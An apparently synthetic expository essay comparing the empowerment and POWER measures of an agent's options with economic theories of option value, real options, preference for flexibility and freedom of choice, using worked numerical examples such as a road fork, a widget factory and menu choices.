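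Recent work still uses this approximation. Controllers usually estimate capacity by simulating small random actions around a plan of doing nothing, then use a separate rule to decide what to do. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead centre the simulated actions on a candidate plan, search for the plan with the highest empowerment, carry out its first action and plan again. A simulated hopping robot dropped from a height recovered from its fall with no reward for getting up. It stayed in a crouch, which was more controllable than standing straight. Their empowerment measure equals the standard estimate when the plan is to do nothing. For any other plan, it measures how much the agent could vary the outcome around that plan, so it describes a course of action as well as a state.

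### What the originators claimed

Klyubin and colleagues summed up empowerment in 2005 as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." As a rule of thumb, they suggested that people who don't know what to do should choose actions that lead to more status, power, money and control. This is close to the lists that Omohundro and Bostrom drew up a few years later, but the Hertfordshire papers present empowerment as a motive that evolution might have given animals or a designer might give a robot.

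Klyubin and colleagues' "central hypothesis" was that some local and universal utility function helps individuals survive and so speeds up evolution. They proposed empowerment as a candidate. The 2008 paper distinguishes a strong principle, that organisms measure and maximise empowerment directly, from a weak one, that evolution produces organisms that behave roughly as if they did. They thought the strong principle unlikely and the weak one possible. They said explicitly that they were offering a principle and had not identified a biological mechanism.

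By 2013, Salge and colleagues had separated the programme into three hypotheses:

- Without specific goals, organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment.
- Adaptation by natural selection increases an organism's empowerment.
- In artificial agents, maximising empowerment produces behaviour that helps with a range of goals.

They wrote that no work so far had argued conclusively for any of them. They named a clear exception to the third: an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state someone wants if that state is not highly empowered.

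None of these texts contains a theorem about what agents with other goals would do. An agent that maximises empowerment prefers the junction to L because its designer programmed it to prefer states with more empowerment. Turner and colleagues ask whether an agent would go right when its reward function has no term for options. Channel capacity cannot settle this question, because its definition includes no reward function. The action distribution that achieves the maximum does not predict behaviour either. It is used only to score the state, and even an agent that seeks empowerment need not act on it.

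In the 2008 paper's one claim about goals in general, Klyubin and colleagues argue that a highly empowered state is a good guess at where to be in case a goal suddenly emerges. They test this on the goal of having the pole fall to the right, which balancing does nothing to achieve. A controller that has kept the pole upright can easily let it fall, but one that has let it fall cannot get it back up. This is an informal argument for what Thorstad calls Goal Realization, and it covers only one machine. To turn this into a proof, they would have had to specify which goals might emerge and how likely each one was.

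## Option value and real options in economics

Economists who model options start by specifying what Klyubin and colleagues left open. They list what might happen, assign each possibility a probability, and calculate how much one decision-maker would give up to keep a choice available. They have used "option value" to mean at least three such amounts, which measure different things and can have different signs.

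### Paying for a park you may never visit

Burton Weisbrod introduced option value in 1964 with the example of a privately owned park that contains something irreplaceable, such as giant sequoias. Suppose the owner can't cover the park's costs even by charging each visitor the most that visitor will pay. Weisbrod argued that closing the park could still be inefficient, because other people, including some who will never go, would pay something for the chance to visit later, and the owner has no way to collect this money. Closing the park is a mistake if that money would have covered the shortfall.

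Weisbrod thought every good had some option value, but that it was significant only if people buy the good rarely and unpredictably and cannot store it, and if restarting production would be very expensive. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) adds a condition from Millard Long, one of his critics, that the good must have no close substitutes.

Long also doubted that option value was anything new, calling it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Consumer's surplus is the most a person would pay for something minus what they do pay. Later writers made the question precise by defining the option price as the most a person would pay now for guaranteed access, and option value as the option price minus the expected consumer's surplus. In 1971, Cicchetti and Freeman concluded that option value is positive for anyone who dislikes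 risk. A year later, Schmalensee showed that it can be positive or negative.

For example, a woman has $400 and an even chance of wanting to visit the park. If she does, the visit will be worth $300 to her, so her expected surplus is $150. Her satisfaction rises with the square root of her money, so she is risk-averse.

| How she sees the visit | Her position without access | Her position with access, after paying p | Option price | Option value |
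|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing it would be like losing $300 | $100 or $400 | $400 − p for certain | $175 | +$25 |
| Having it would be like gaining $300 | $400 for certain | $700 − p or $400 − p | $136 | −$14 |

Her surplus and her dislike of risk are the same in both cases. In the first, buying access removes a risk, so she pays more than the expected surplus. In the second, buying access is a gamble, because she may pay for a treat she turns out not to want.

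The sign therefore depends on whether preserving the park or losing it is riskier for the people concerned. Reiling and Anderson point out that the output of a project that destroys a natural area, such as electricity from a dam, can also have option value. They cite Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind's argument that the cost of bearing a risk is close to zero when a large population shares it. In that case, a government has little reason to add a premium for risk.

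### The value of waiting for information

Weisbrod's premium disappears for a person who is indifferent to risk. In 1974, Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, identified a benefit of waiting that remains even for such a person. They considered a wilderness that someone could develop but never restore. If research may later show what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now lets the decision-maker use the results. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value.

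*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines quasi-option value by comparing two people who both preserve the wilderness now and can develop it later. Only one of them expects to learn the wilderness's true value before choosing again. Quasi-option value is how much more that person's position is worth than the other's. It can't be negative, because that person can always ignore what they learn.

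In Traeger's first example, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to return 2 or 0. Starting it now is worth nothing on average. Someone who waits to learn the return will go ahead only if it is 2, and so has a 1/2 chance of gaining 1. Waiting is therefore worth 1/2 before discounting, all of which is quasi-option value.

The option to act later can also be valuable even if no new information arrives, since the alternative may be never to act at all. Traeger calls this the "simple option value" and proves that acting now is best only if the project's net present value (its discounted benefits minus its discounted costs) exceeds the sum of the simple option value and the quasi-option value. A positive quasi-option value alone is therefore not enough reason to wait.

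### The factory

Business investment has the same structure. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a firm with an investment opportunity has a similar right to pay the cost of a project and receive whatever the project is worth. Stewart Myers called such rights "real options" in 1977, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized the idea in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

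The factory costs $1,600, takes no time to build, and produces one widget a year forever with no running costs. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will go to $300 or $100 with equal probability and stay there. The interest rate is 10%, and the firm cannot recover its money after building. The expected price is $200 in every year, so building now is worth

−1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = 600

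A firm that waits a year builds only if the price rises. Seen from today, waiting is worth

½ × (−1,600 + 300 + 300/0.1)/1.1 ≈ 773

The course notes *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets* give the same two figures. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) had used the example with every dollar amount halved, and got $300 and $386.

Business students usually learn to invest whenever net present value is positive. If the firm followed that rule here, it would build at once and give up $173. The rule would be right if the firm could only build now or never, but it leaves out the cost of giving up the chance to wait. Pindyck counts the whole $773 as part of the cost of building now, which brings the full cost to $2,373 for a factory worth $2,200.

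A third plan shows where the gain from waiting comes from. Suppose the firm waits a year and then builds whatever the price.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Never build | $0 |
| Build next year at either price | $545 |
| Build now | $600 |
| Build next year only if the price rises | $773 |

Delay by itself loses the firm $55, because it misses a $200 sale and saves only $145 in interest on the building cost. Learning the price before deciding adds $227, because if the price falls, the firm can avoid building a factory that would lose money. The net gain from waiting is $173.

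Under Traeger's definitions, the quasi-option value is $227, the simple option value is $545, and Dixit and Pindyck's value of being able to postpone is $173. The right to invest, also called the option's value, is worth $773. Anthony Fisher argued in 2000 that the quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's value were equivalent. Mensink and Requate's *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005) showed that they are not, and split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the value of information (the $227 gain in this example) and the value of postponement (the $55 loss).

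If the factory cost $1,200 instead, the quasi-option value would still be positive, at about $45, but the firm should build now because that would be worth $1,000 and waiting about $955. The two plans are equally good at a cost of about $1,283. At the original cost of $1,600, the firm should wait unless the probability of a price rise is above 0.88.

Pindyck shows that waiting would still be better even if the firm could protect itself against a price fall. The firm could remove the risk by selling widgets in advance on a futures market, but building now would still be worth only $600.

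### How much more than its cost a project must be worth

In the factory example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel (1986) studied a firm that never stops receiving news. The firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time for a project worth V, and V changes continuously and unpredictably. Pindyck derives their rule for when to invest using three quantities:

- σ is the volatility of the project, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V.
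- r is the risk-free interest rate.
- δ is the payout rate, the yearly income from a completed project as a share of its value. A firm that waits goes without this income.

While the firm waits, its option is worth aV^β, where a is a constant and

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

β is greater than 1 and measures how strongly the option responds to the value of the project. A 1% rise in V raises the option's value by about β percent.

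The firm should invest when V reaches a threshold V*. At that point, the option must be worth exactly what the firm gets by using it, so aV*^β = V* − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate, or the firm could do better by investing at a different point. This gives βaV*^(β−1) = 1. Multiplying the second equation by V* and substituting the first gives β(V* − I) = V*, and therefore

V*/I = β/(β − 1)

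With volatility at 20% and interest and payout both at 4%, r − δ is zero and 2r/σ² is 2. Then β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and the threshold is also 2, so the firm should not invest until the project is worth twice what it costs. Under the usual rule, the firm would invest at a ratio of 1, when the net present value is zero but the option is worth a quarter of the project's cost.

| Volatility | Interest | Payout | β | Invest when V/I reaches |
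|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 4% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 4% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 8% | 4% | 1.56 | 2.78 |

Greater volatility makes the option more valuable and the firm slower to use it, even if the firm is indifferent to risk. The firm benefits fully if V rises, but it can decline to invest if V falls. Pindyck suggests that this effect explains why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for oil-bearing land while spending less on developing it. The price of oil had fallen, but future prices had become more uncertain.

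A higher payout makes waiting more expensive and lowers the threshold. With no payout, waiting would cost nothing and the firm would never invest. As the payout becomes very large, the threshold falls towards 1 and the usual rule becomes correct. The risk that competitors will enter the market can have the same effect as a payout. If the market has room for only one firm, waiting may mean losing the opportunity altogether.

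### The fork with unknown payoffs

The same calculation works at the fork. Suppose a traveller doesn't know what L, A or B would be worth to her. She thinks each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If she goes right, she will learn the values of A and B at the junction, before she picks an exit. The option value of going right is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]) = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

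The first term is her average payoff if she chooses after learning, and the second is the highest average payoff she can get if she chooses without learning. Going left is also worth 1/2 to her, so she should be willing to pay up to 1/6 to go right.

The junction's POWER is also 2/3, but POWER averages over many possible goals, while this calculation averages over one traveller's uncertainty about her own payoffs.

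Her option value depends on three conditions, and without any one of them she would have no reason to pay extra to keep the choice between A and B open:

- **Irreversibility.** If she could return from L at no cost, she could go left first and still visit the junction later.
- **Uncertainty.** If she already knew that A was worth 0.8 and B 0.3, both terms of the formula would be 0.8. She would still go right, but only because A is good, and the option value would be zero.
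- **Learning before the later choice.** If she found out the values only after picking an exit, she would get 1/2 on average from either one.

What she learns must also be able to change her choice. If A's value lay between 0.5 and 1 and B's between 0 and 0.5, she would be uncertain about both values but would choose A whatever she learned. Her option value also falls as she becomes less likely to learn the values in time. With a one in four chance, it would be 1/24.

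Even the full option value of 1/6 doesn't determine which way she should go. If she knew L was worth 0.6, she should still go right, because 2/3 is higher. If she knew it was worth 0.7, she should go left, even though the option value on the right would still be 1/6.

### When learning more favours commitment

It seems natural for someone who expects better information to keep more options open, since a person who has already committed can't use what they learn. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this the irreversibility effect. For instance, a government that expects good research on tropical forests should clear less forest now, even though the research may find that forests are worth less than people think.

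The irreversibility effect always holds at the fork, because a traveller who goes left has no later choice that information could improve, so better information can raise only the value of going right. But many real choices reduce flexibility without removing it, so information can be useful whichever choice a person makes. Graham-Tomasi notes that the effect does not hold without further restrictions on the model.

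Packing for a trip is a counterexample. A traveller must buy a bag today and pack it tomorrow. She will need either a raincoat or a sunhat, with equal probability, and having the right one is worth 1 to her. A small bag holds one of them, while a large bag holds both but costs 0.2 more.

| | Small bag | Large bag |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast before packing | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Perfect forecast before packing | 1.0 | 0.8 |

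The large bag is more flexible, because everything that fits in the small bag also fits in the large one. She should buy the large bag without a forecast and the small one with a forecast. The forecast substitutes for the extra room, so it is worth 0.5 with the small bag and nothing with the large one. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, whereas here it becomes less valuable.

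*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gave a general condition for the effect. In the forest example, it concerns how the value of one more uncleared hectare varies with the government's beliefs. Better research will move those beliefs further from where they are now, in one direction or the other. If the value is a convex function of beliefs (one that curves upwards), these larger movements raise its average, so the government should clear less. If the function is concave, they lower the average, so the government should clear more. Graham-Tomasi proves that the function is convex in his models of exhaustible and renewable resources.

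Saving can fail the condition. Money in the bank is flexible, and someone who will learn more about investment returns can use it better. This is a reason to save more, because each dollar saved will do more good, but also a reason to save less, because a smaller sum will pay for the same standard of living later. The second reason outweighs the first for people who strongly prefer steady spending over time, which economists call a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies this as a case where the effect fails.

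Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, went further than Epstein by finding a necessary and sufficient condition on a model's basic assumptions for the effect of future information to be unambiguous. The effect is ambiguous in general, but all the classical models in the literature meet the condition. The models that made the irreversibility effect look like a general law were therefore special cases. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already found that some conclusions about quasi-option value change when the choice is how much land to develop instead of whether to develop it.

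Graham-Tomasi also defines quasi-option value differently from Traeger, as the tax on using up a resource that would make someone who ignores future information act like someone who takes it into account. This tax can be negative, because the irreversibility effect can fail. Traeger's version is never negative, because it measures what information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait.

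All these models assume that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, but sometimes the only way to get it is to act. Graham-Tomasi gives the example of oil under a wilderness, where some development is needed to find out how much oil there is. If the traveller at the fork would learn nothing at the junction until she tried one of the exits, going right would be worth no more to her than going left.

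### Different owners, different values

An option's value depends on who holds it. Suppose three firms could each build the widget factory on the same site and would face the same future widget price. The first thinks a price rise is as likely as a fall, so it should wait. The second puts the probability of a rise at 0.9 and should build now, because building now is worth $1,400 to it and waiting is worth only $1,391. The third agrees with the first about prices but can build for $1,200, so it should build now.

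Financial markets can remove some of these differences. If a firm can trade assets whose prices move exactly with the price of widgets, it can combine them with its investment opportunity so that the risks cancel out. Pindyck uses this method to value the option in his half-scale example at $386, the same as before, without needing to know the owner's attitude to risk. The value still depends on the owner's building costs and what the factory can produce. The method may not work for a new product unrelated to anything already traded, and Pindyck notes that theory then gives no "correct" discount rate.

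Economists treat uncertainty about one's own later tastes as a separate reason to prefer flexibility. In every case, the result is an option's value to one decision-maker with particular beliefs and payoffs. At the fork, the traveller's 1/6 is an average over her own uncertainty, so it doesn't measure how many people who already knew what they wanted would go right.

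## Preference for flexibility when future tastes are unknown

The traveller at the fork didn't know what A and B would be worth, but a person can also know exactly what her options are like and still be unsure which she will want. Tjalling Koopmans drew attention to this kind of uncertainty in 1964. He treated a decision made today as a choice among sets of later options, made by someone who doesn't yet know what she will prefer.

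Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, formalized the idea in a theorem that expresses the value of a set of options as a sum over possible future tastes. This sum is almost the formula for average optimal value.

### Choosing a menu

In these models, a person first picks a set of items, called a menu, and later picks one item from it. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini describe someone who must decide now which menu she will order from at a dinner several months away. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver suppose the diner can't tell whether she will want salad or steak.

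If a diner knows what she will want, a menu is worth only as much to her as its best dish. For example, if she were sure she would want steak, adding a second dish to a steak-only menu would not make it worth more to her. So if she strictly prefers the two-dish menu to each one-dish menu, her ranking cannot come from a single known taste. Kreps inferred her uncertainty about her future tastes from this preference alone.

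His theorem applies to a finite set of items and a person who can rank all the menus made from them, without cycles. It places two further conditions on her ranking:

- A menu is at least as good as every smaller menu contained in it.
- If adding some items to a menu brings no improvement, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings none either. If salad adds nothing to a menu of steak, it adds nothing to a menu of steak and fish.

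Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is some set of tastes, with a utility U(b, t) for each item b under each taste t, such that she ranks menus by

V(x) = Σ max U(b, t)

The maximum is over the items b in menu x, and the sum is over the tastes t. The formula describes someone who expects to learn her taste after choosing the menu but before ordering.

With two dishes, the tastes are easy to construct. Suppose she ranks {salad} lowest, then {steak}, then both together. Any three increasing numbers can represent this ranking, so let the menus be worth 1, 2 and 3. Under one taste, salad has a utility of 1 and steak 0. Under the other, steak has a utility of 2 and salad 0. Adding the best available utility under each taste gives 1 for {salad}, 2 for {steak} and 3 for both together.

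The person choosing need not think in terms of a list of future tastes herself. Kreps suggested in 1992 that the model could describe someone who knows that her picture of the future is incomplete but can't list what is missing. Dekel and colleagues take up this interpretation, but they leave open whether a person who acts as if she had a complete list of future tastes really faces anything unforeseen.

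### The match with POWER

To write average optimal value in the same form, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, the discounted number of times the agent expects to be in each state. An agent at the junction with γ at 0.9 that exits to A makes one visit to the junction and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to A. The value of a policy is the sum of these visits multiplied by the rewards of the states. If F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from state s, then

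average optimal value at s = E[max Σ f(s′)R(s′)]

The maximum is over the visit distributions f in F(s), the sum is over states s′, and the expectation is over reward functions R. Each part has a counterpart in Kreps's formula.

| Menu choice | Average optimal value |
|---|---|
| Menu | Visit distributions available from a state |
| Item on the menu | One visit distribution |
| Possible taste | Reward function |
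| Utility of an item under a taste | Visits multiplied by rewards |
| Best item under a taste | Optimal value for a reward function |
| Weights on tastes (absorbed into U) | Probability distribution over reward functions |
| Value of the menu | Average optimal value of the state |

POWER, which drops the reward for the first visit and rescales the rest, has the same form. After those corrections, the discount weights on future states add up to 1, so each item is formally a lottery over states, even though nothing in this environment is random. If the agent exits from the junction to A, all the weight is on A. If it starts at the fork, goes right and then exits to A, the weight is 0.1 on the junction and 0.9 on A.

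POWER is even closer to the model of Dekel and colleagues than to Kreps's original. They extended his theorem to menus of lotteries and required each possible taste to rank lotteries by expected utility, as a reward function ranks visit distributions. In the additive version of their theorem, an integral over tastes replaces Kreps's sum, so the set of tastes can be infinite. POWER is an instance of this formula, with reward functions as the tastes.

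On the fork, three equally likely tastes are enough to reproduce the POWER values for independent uniform rewards when γ is 1. The utilities in the table are the average values of the highest, middle and lowest of three uniform draws.

| | L | A | B | Best of A and B | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First taste | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second taste | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
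| Third taste | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The average for L is the POWER of L, the average for the best of A and B is the POWER of the junction, and the average for the best of all three is the POWER of the fork. The formula for someone choosing a restaurant therefore gives the same numbers as the formula for a population of agents with different goals.

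### What Kreps's theorem leaves open

The two theories use this formula in opposite directions. Turner and colleagues start with a distribution over reward functions and calculate each state's value. Kreps starts with a ranking of menus and proves that some collection of tastes would produce it. He doesn't say which tastes people have, so his theorem can't be used to choose between two menus unless one contains the other.

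At the fork, the choice is between {L} and {A, B}. Kreps's conditions require {A, B} to be at least as good as {A} and as {B}, and {L, A, B} to be at least as good as every other menu. They don't restrict how {L} compares with {A, B}, since neither contains the other. Someone who is nearly certain she will want L can therefore satisfy both conditions and go left, so a preference for flexibility in Kreps's sense doesn't imply a preference for the branch with more options.

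Kreps's model also has only two stages, has no discount rate, and doesn't specify which choices lead to which others. A Markov decision process supplies that structure, because the paths available from one state depend on the paths available from the states that follow it. It also limits which menus the agent can choose. The person in Kreps's model can rank all seven menus made from L, A and B, but an agent at the fork can't choose {L, A}.

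Economists later added some of this structure. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* gives the value of a menu as a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a decision today in terms of the value of the decisions it leads to. The person in this model is uncertain about her taste for immediate consumption in each period, and her current taste may help predict the next. POWER, by contrast, is calculated with reward functions that are each drawn once and never change.

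### Why the weights are not unique

Kreps proved that suitable tastes exist, but many different collections of tastes fit the same ranking. In the salad and steak example, the two-dish menu could have been worth 2.5 instead of 3 without changing the ranking of the menus. The taste that only salad satisfies would then get a utility of 0.5, the taste that only steak satisfies would get 1.5, and a third taste that either dish satisfies equally would get 0.5.

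An example from Dekel and colleagues, adapted here to the fork, shows that two collections of tastes can explain the same ranking with no taste in common. No taste in the table above is indifferent between two end states. In a second collection, each of three tastes values a different end state at 3/4 and is indifferent between the other two, valuing each at 1/2. Menus with one, two and three end states are worth 7/12, 2/3 and 3/4 under this collection, and 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 under the first, so both rank larger menus above smaller ones.

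Lotteries can separate the two. Consider a menu with L and a coin flip between A and B, and add a coin flip between L and B:

| Collection of tastes | Before the addition | After the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Three strict rankings | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| One favourite, two ties | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Under the third strict ranking, the new coin flip is better than anything else on the menu, so adding it raises the menu's value. But someone whose tastes each have one favourite gains nothing from it. How a person ranks the menus with and without the coin flip can therefore rule out one of the explanations.

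Dekel and colleagues proved a general result: if every later taste ranks lotteries by expected utility, and every taste in the collection matters to some comparison of menus, then a ranking of lottery menus fits only one finite collection of tastes. The main condition for such a representation is that the person choosing doesn't care whether she may also randomise among the items on her menu. Because the collection is unique, it is meaningful to compare people. If one person values an addition to a menu whenever another does, the first person's tastes include every taste that gives the second a reason to want flexibility.

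*Rationalizability of menu preferences* points out that this precision requires the person to rank menus of lotteries, which is more demanding than ranking menus of outcomes.

Even then, we can't infer the probability of each taste from the ranking. Suppose we raise the probability of the first taste on the fork, under which L is best, from 1/3 to 2/3 and halve all its utilities. We also lower the probability of each of the other two tastes from 1/3 to 1/6 and double their utilities. Every product of probability and utility stays the same, so every menu keeps its value, but the probability that L is best has risen from 1/3 to 2/3.

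Her ranking of menus therefore can't show whether L is likely to be her favourite when she comes to choose. Two people could agree about the value of every menu, including that {A, B} is better than {L}, and still differ on whether their future tastes will probably favour going left. Turner and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by specifying the distribution and scale of the rewards before they calculate anything, but they have to defend that choice of scale if they want to interpret the resulting average.

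There are several ways to recover the probabilities. Dekel and colleagues suggest creating a common scale by adding something, such as money, that the person values in the same way whatever her taste. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, lets her ranking of menus depend on observable circumstances. Ahn and Sarver combine her choice of menu with the frequencies of her later choices from it. If she correctly anticipates those choices, these data together determine the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities.

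### Arrow's measure of freedom

Kenneth Arrow used the same calculation in "A Note on Freedom and Flexibility" (1995) to measure how much freedom a set of options gives a person. Foster, in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, describes his measure as the expected utility of the best option when the person's later preferences have known probabilities. In symbols, for a set of options A, this is

E[max U(b)]

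where the maximum is over the options b in A and the expectation is over the possible utility functions U. Arrow takes the probabilities as given, so on that point his measure is closer to POWER than Kreps's theorem is.

Foster notes two special cases. If one utility function has a probability of 1, a set is worth only as much as its best option under that function. If every preference ordering is possible and equally likely, Arrow's measure can rank sets by how many options they contain. POWER likewise ranks rooms by their number of terminal exits when the rewards are independent and uniform.

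Amartya Sen objected to counting options without considering preferences. Counting gives a person who may only hop home on one leg as much freedom as one who may only walk home normally, which Sen thought absurd for someone who would rather walk. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Salvador Barberà, Walter Bossert and Prasanta Pattanaik, adds that if she can already walk, permission to hop as well doesn't really add to her freedom. An average over tastes can fit both points if tastes that favour hopping have zero probability. If rewards were independent and identically distributed, hopping would be as likely as walking to be the best way home, so the option to hop would have positive value.

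Someone still has to decide whose tastes count. The survey describes a proposal by Jones and Sugden to use the preferences that any reasonable person might have in the agent's position, even if the agent has none of them. An option then adds freedom only if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else available. This resembles averaging over reward functions that a particular agent doesn't have, although the proposal requires no probabilities.

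Foster's own approach, effective freedom, also works without probabilities. One set gives at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every possible taste. He imagines a film fan, Kamala, who judges four films by their dance scenes on some nights and their fight scenes on others. Her rankings under the two tastes are exact opposites. The pair with the best dance film and the best fight film still gives her more effective freedom than the other pair, because it contains her favourite under each taste.

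At the fork, though, effective freedom doesn't rank {L} against {A, B} if some tastes put L first and others put it last. Averaging does rank them, by weighing the gains under some tastes against the losses under others. A claim about what most tastes favour is weaker than Foster's condition, which requires all tastes to agree. Unlike Arrow's average, it doesn't account for how much better one menu is than the other under each taste.

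People may also value freedom for reasons these calculations omit. The survey mentions John Stuart Mill's argument that making choices develops a person's faculties, and Robert Nozick's that shaping one's own life gives it meaning. Arrow's *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), a later comment on Sen's work, gave the flexibility interpretation only mild support.

### When a larger menu is worse

Kreps's first condition implies that an extra item never hurts. POWER has the same property if the extra option leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. The agent can ignore an option it doesn't want, so adding an option can't lower the best value for any reward function, or the average of those best values.

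Temptation gives people a reason to avoid options they don't expect to choose. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled this in 2001 by giving a person two utility functions: u for what she thinks best when she chooses a menu, and v for what tempts her when she sees the food. The value of a menu x is

max [u(b) + v(b)] − max v(b)

with both maxima over the items b on the menu. Suppose u is 1 for salad and 0 for a burger, while v is 0 for salad and 0.6 for the burger. The salad-only menu is worth 1 and the burger-only menu is worth 0. From a menu with both, she orders salad, but resisting the burger costs her 0.6, so that menu is worth only 0.4. If the burger's v were 1.5, she would order it, and the menu with both would be worth 0.

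Dekel and colleagues account for temptation by allowing some tastes to have negative weights. A person will act on such a taste if it prevails, but when she chooses the menu she would rather leave it unsatisfied. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that she always ranks the union of two menus between the two, but Dekel and colleagues give a counterexample. One menu has a healthy snack and a sweet one, and the other has the same healthy snack and a salty one. Someone who might crave either sugar or salt can rank the combined menu below both.

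POWER can't represent this because it averages over reward functions, weighting each by its probability, and probabilities are never negative. It also assumes that the agent makes each choice using the same goal that is used to evaluate it. Allowing negative weights lets the formula fit more rankings. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) derives an additive representation that relaxes both of Kreps's substantive conditions.

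Larger menus can also be harder to use. Dekel and colleagues mention that a person may find a long menu difficult to analyse, and Arlegi studies people who prefer smaller menus because they can't compare the options they are inclined to choose. Ordinary POWER can't reflect this difficulty, but the version for agents that may not find the best policy can reflect some of it, because extra actions can make a good policy harder to find.

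Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) analysed bargaining and deterrence, identified a reason to give up options that applies even to someone who is neither tempted nor confused. Suppose an army holds the far bank of a river, with a bridge behind it. If the enemy attacks, retreating is worth 0 to the army and fighting −1. If the enemy stays away, the army keeps its position, which is worth 2. The enemy gains 1 if it attacks and the army retreats, loses 1 if it attacks and the army fights, and gets 0 if it stays away.

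If the bridge is standing, the enemy expects the army to retreat, so it attacks and the army gets 0. If the army burns the bridge where the enemy can see it, the enemy expects a fight and stays away, and the army gets 2. The option to retreat hurts the army because retreating is its best response to an attack, which makes attacking worthwhile for the enemy.

A Markov decision process can model this case if its transition probabilities describe how the enemy responds to the bridge. Burning the bridge then removes an action but also makes the enemy stay away. The army can now reach outcomes that it couldn't while the bridge stood, so for some distributions of reward functions it has more POWER without the bridge.

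## Where average optimal value and empowerment disagree

POWER and empowerment often agree. For example, both rank states by their number of terminal exits if the agent can reach each exit with certainty and the rewards are independent and uniform. They can disagree when the agent passes through other states on the way to an exit, when its actions sometimes fail, or when some outcomes are irrelevant to every goal.

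In his thesis, Turner wrote that POWER "seems better than" empowerment as a measure of an agent's power. His main evidence is a short appendix to the paper by Turner and colleagues, which describes two situations where they find empowerment's results counterintuitive.

### Two counterexamples about paths

The first disagreement concerns empowerment's horizon n, which Turner and colleagues call an arbitrary choice that ignores the agent's discount rate. They describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows.

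In an environment with a hub and two rooms, the agent's empowerment at the hub depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. From the hub the agent can enter either room, and from either room it can only return to the hub. After an odd number of steps, it is in the room it chose last, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, it is always back in the hub, so its empowerment is 0.

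POWER counts every step, so it avoids this problem. With independent uniform rewards, the hub has the same POWER as the lower state of the left room in Turner and colleagues' main environment. This value falls smoothly from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is 1.

Averaging empowerment over many horizons would also give the hub a stable value of half a bit. But it would not resolve the second counterexample, in which two states have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control over its path.

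Two small railways show how this can happen. On each, a train leaves a depot, passes through one of two villages, and ends in one of two cities, where it stays. On the first railway, each village has a track to only one city, a different one for each village. On the second, each village has tracks to both cities. On both railways, the train can be in either village after one step and in either city after two or more, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

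Now suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 at the first village, 1 at the city that the first railway connects only to the second village, and 0 everywhere else. The train can collect both rewards on the second railway but only one on the first. POWER reflects this difference:

| Discount rate | POWER on the first railway | POWER on the second railway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.667 |
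| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At γ = 1 only the final city counts, so the railways are equally good. Turner and colleagues prove that, in their own pair of states, the state with more control has strictly more POWER at every discount rate between 0 and 1 if the rewards are independent and come from the same continuous distribution.

### Measuring capacity on whole trajectories

Turner and colleagues concede that researchers could adjust empowerment to handle both cases. They suggest measuring the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole trajectory of states, using stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

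This does fix both examples. At the hub, the agent can either always choose X or always choose Y. These two policies produce different trajectories, so capacity is 1 bit at every horizon. The first railway has two possible routes and the second has four, so their capacities are 1 bit and 2 bits. Turner and colleagues still think POWER suits Markov decision processes better, because its definition uses optimal value.

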